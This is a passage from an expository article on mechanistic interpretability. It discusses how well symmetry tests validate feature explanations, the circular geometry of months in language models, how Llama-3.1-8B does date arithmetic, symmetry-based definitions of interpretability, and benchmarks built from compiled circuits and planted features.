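| Two, opposite | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Three | 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Four | 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |

Both accounts give the right answer on all 16 images. Both intermediate quantities are invariant under D4, so each contains only the trivial irrep, and by Schur's lemma either can feed an invariant output. The proposed explanation passes every symmetry check, but it is wrong. Two tests that don't use the symmetry would expose the mistake. If all four corners are dark grey, with brightness 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and the network answers yes, while the explanation predicts no. On an image with three lit corners, the intermediate value is 3 rather than 1.

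A symmetry test can also miss errors in directional features. Suppose a feature points towards the brighter side of the square, but the explanation describes it as pointing towards the darker side. Reversing an arrow commutes with every rotation and reflection, so the reversed description transforms exactly as the correct one does, and it passes the same tests.

A pass still excludes 99.9 percent of the possible yes-or-no rules for the 16 images. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules, and only 2⁶ = 64 are invariant, because an invariant rule makes one choice for each of the six orbits. But researchers don't propose rules at random, and the ones they think of for a symmetric task are usually symmetric already. A pass is therefore good evidence against a random dictionary but does little to rule out a sensible alternative.

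A pass also doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because rotating an input intervenes on the input and not on the feature. Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence of correlation, evidence from interventions, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened on a particular input. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported.

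### How exact the symmetries of language are

Most features of language, such as sentiment or tense, have no known symmetry group. The calendar is an exception, and language models do arrange the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words appear near each other. They use the normalised score

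M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together and P_i is the frequency of word i. If the score for two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the table M is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, and simple word-embedding models learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. When the score falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave dominates. Its sine and cosine place the 12 months on a circle.

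Karkada and colleagues deleted all the scores between pairs of months from a table built from Wikipedia, and the month embeddings, excluding the ambiguous word "May", still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to restore the circle.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other groups and measure how closely each symmetry holds. For the months and chords, they replace each entry of the table with the average of all the entries that the symmetry would make equal. For the sky, they average the similarities between a language model's activations for pairs of objects about the same angular distance apart. The R² below would be 1 for an exact symmetry.

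| Words | Transformations | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Shifts around the year | Wikipedia text | 0.87 |
| 24 major and minor chords | Transposition and inversion | Bach's chorales | 0.82 |
| 188 stars and constellations | Rotations of the sky | Activations of Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 |

These are real regularities. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.82, and shuffling the stars gave 0.002. But they are far from exact. About 13 percent of the variation in the month scores breaks the symmetry, whereas rotating an isolated molecule does not change its energy. An SAE that treats December differently from June may be describing the model correctly. The symmetry also depends on the text. In four stargazing guides, the scores for pairs of objects correlated at 0.22 to 0.45 with the cosine of the angle between them, but in a much larger sample of Wikipedia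 the correlation was 0.01. Storan and colleagues chose those guides because they showed the correlation, and they accept that many families of words will lack this structure.

Historical years lack even an approximate symmetry group, because shifting them by a century moves some off the end of the list. Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve for them instead of a circle.

### A circle that the model does not add with

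Unlike statistics about the calendar, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" have exact answers, and together the answers have exact C12 symmetry. A natural explanation for how the model answers them is that it adds by rotating around its circle of months, as small networks do when they learn modular addition.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding six to eight to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. They located a small subspace of the activations that carried the sum and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across such experiments, the model gave the expected sum, with or without the extra 100, more than 60 percent of the time and never gave a month.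 Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March and would have the same position on a 12-month circle. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. Their responses repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. The circle of months is present at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the position where the model produces its answer, the circle appears reliably only several layers after the addition.

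The rotation account respects C12 perfectly and predicts the right answers, so it is a real counterpart of the brightest-corner explanation. But a symmetry test at the right layer could have refuted it. Suppose a layer keeps only the sum. "One month after December" and "two months after November" both give 13, so their activations are equal. Moving the starting month forward by one turns them into "one month after January" and "two months after December", which give 2 and 14, so their activations are no longer equal. By Sun's condition, no action of C12 on that layer exists. The model's mistakes are also evidence against the rotation account, because most of its errors on offsets of up to a year came on questions that wrap past December.

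Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model. They also had to amplify the periodic features tenfold to steer the answers, which suggests that these features are not the whole mechanism.

A frequency spectrum can mislead in a similar way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many kinds of language model learn number features with strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10, but only some allow a linear classifier to read the number's remainder. The paper proves that such a spectrum is necessary for reading the remainder this way, but not sufficient. For instance, the feature cos(2πn/5) has all its power at period 5, but it can't distinguish remainders 1 and 4 because it takes the same value for both.

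### Symmetry as the definition of interpretability

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use symmetry for another purpose. They want it to define which models are interpretable in the first place. Their definition is relative to a particular human user and has four conditions:

- The user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and predicting from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
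- The model keeps only the information that the task needs.
- Its concepts mean the same to the user as they do in the model.
- It has a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear formula.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) later derived three conditions from assumptions about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. A change that makes an object rounder to the user must also raise the model's score for "round". A change that affects none of the shared concepts must leave the output unchanged, so if a model recognises apples only by size and roundness, turning one upside down can't change its answer. Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow.

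The transformations here come from the user's concepts, whereas in a symmetry test they come from the domain. The conditions also apply to the model rather than to the method that describes it. Even a perfectly correct SAE does not meet them, because the network it describes can still use information outside the dictionary. A network can predict molecular energies with exact rotational invariance and still be opaque, and a user can be satisfied with a short linear formula in a domain that has no symmetry.

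Some of these "symmetries" do not form groups in the usual sense. The set of changes that make an object rounder contains no inverses and no identity, since doing nothing doesn't make an object rounder. Irreps and characters therefore do not apply to this part of the theory.

In their response to the first of the two papers, Joshi and colleagues concede that the approach complements their own, since symmetries specify what an explanation should be invariant to, while causal theory specifies which explanations the evidence can distinguish. They object that the approach leaves unexplained how a violated symmetry leads to a concrete failure. They also expect a streetlight effect, in which researchers overlook structure that matters to the model's computation because it doesn't respect symmetries that humans find natural.

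The later paper partly answers the objection about concrete failures by turning each condition into a score, although a high score is not itself a wrong answer or an unsafe action. For the language model Qwen2.5, Barbiero and colleagues measured how far the next-token prediction depended on the model's written reasoning. The violation was above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

Both papers state that their lists may be incomplete. Barbiero and colleagues reply that newly discovered properties can become additional symmetries. This makes the proposal flexible but hard to refute, especially since, as the later paper notes, any family of functions can be described by the transformations that leave it unchanged.

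The objection about concrete failures has less force against symmetry tests, because a missing latent for horizontal bars is a concrete failure. But the streetlight effect is a real danger, because researchers who choose methods by how well they recover rotated copies may end up with methods that are good at finding rotated copies and little else.

### Compiled networks, planted features and symmetric domains

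| Type of test | How exact the answer is | How natural the network is | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled network | A complete program | Constructed weights, or training towards a prescribed circuit | Components and steps |
| Planted features | Exact directions and activations | Often no network at all | The dictionary |
| Symmetric domain | An exact law, which the network may follow only roughly | Ordinary training, at any size | How the description transforms |

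Of these tests, only those on compiled networks can fully check what a component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 partly synthetic transformer circuits with 163 annotated components. Language-model agents had to explain each component, and no underlying model was best throughout. Checking the brightest-corner explanation against this kind of answer key would immediately show that it is wrong. However, networks made to contain a known circuit may be easier to explain than ordinary ones, a weakness that InterpBench only partly removed.

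Testing a dictionary against planted features gives an equally definite result, but planting the features guarantees the sparse sums that SAEs assume. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) offer a compromise in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward block to be active at a time. The block's output is then exactly a sum of eight known vectors, but the vectors are learned in training rather than planted.

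They gave an SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and compared it with a transcoder, a related method that predicts a block's output from its input. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. Random directions would give roughly 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but did not recover the dictionary. This result makes it harder to dismiss SAE failures on symmetric data as caused only by the symmetry.

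We know the vectors in this answer, but not what they mean. Korznikov and colleagues rely on automated interpretability scores to show that the neurons are understandable. The neurons score 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The gap is large, but Heap and colleagues found that such scores can also be high for networks with random weights.

Of the three approaches, testing on symmetric domains imposes the fewest conditions on the network but also checks the least. Researchers can apply the tests to a full-sized molecular model that was not trained as a test case, which neither of the other approaches permits. To find out how many wrong explanations the symmetry tests miss, one could train a network on a symmetric task to contain a prescribed circuit, write a set of wrong explanations for it, and count how many pass.
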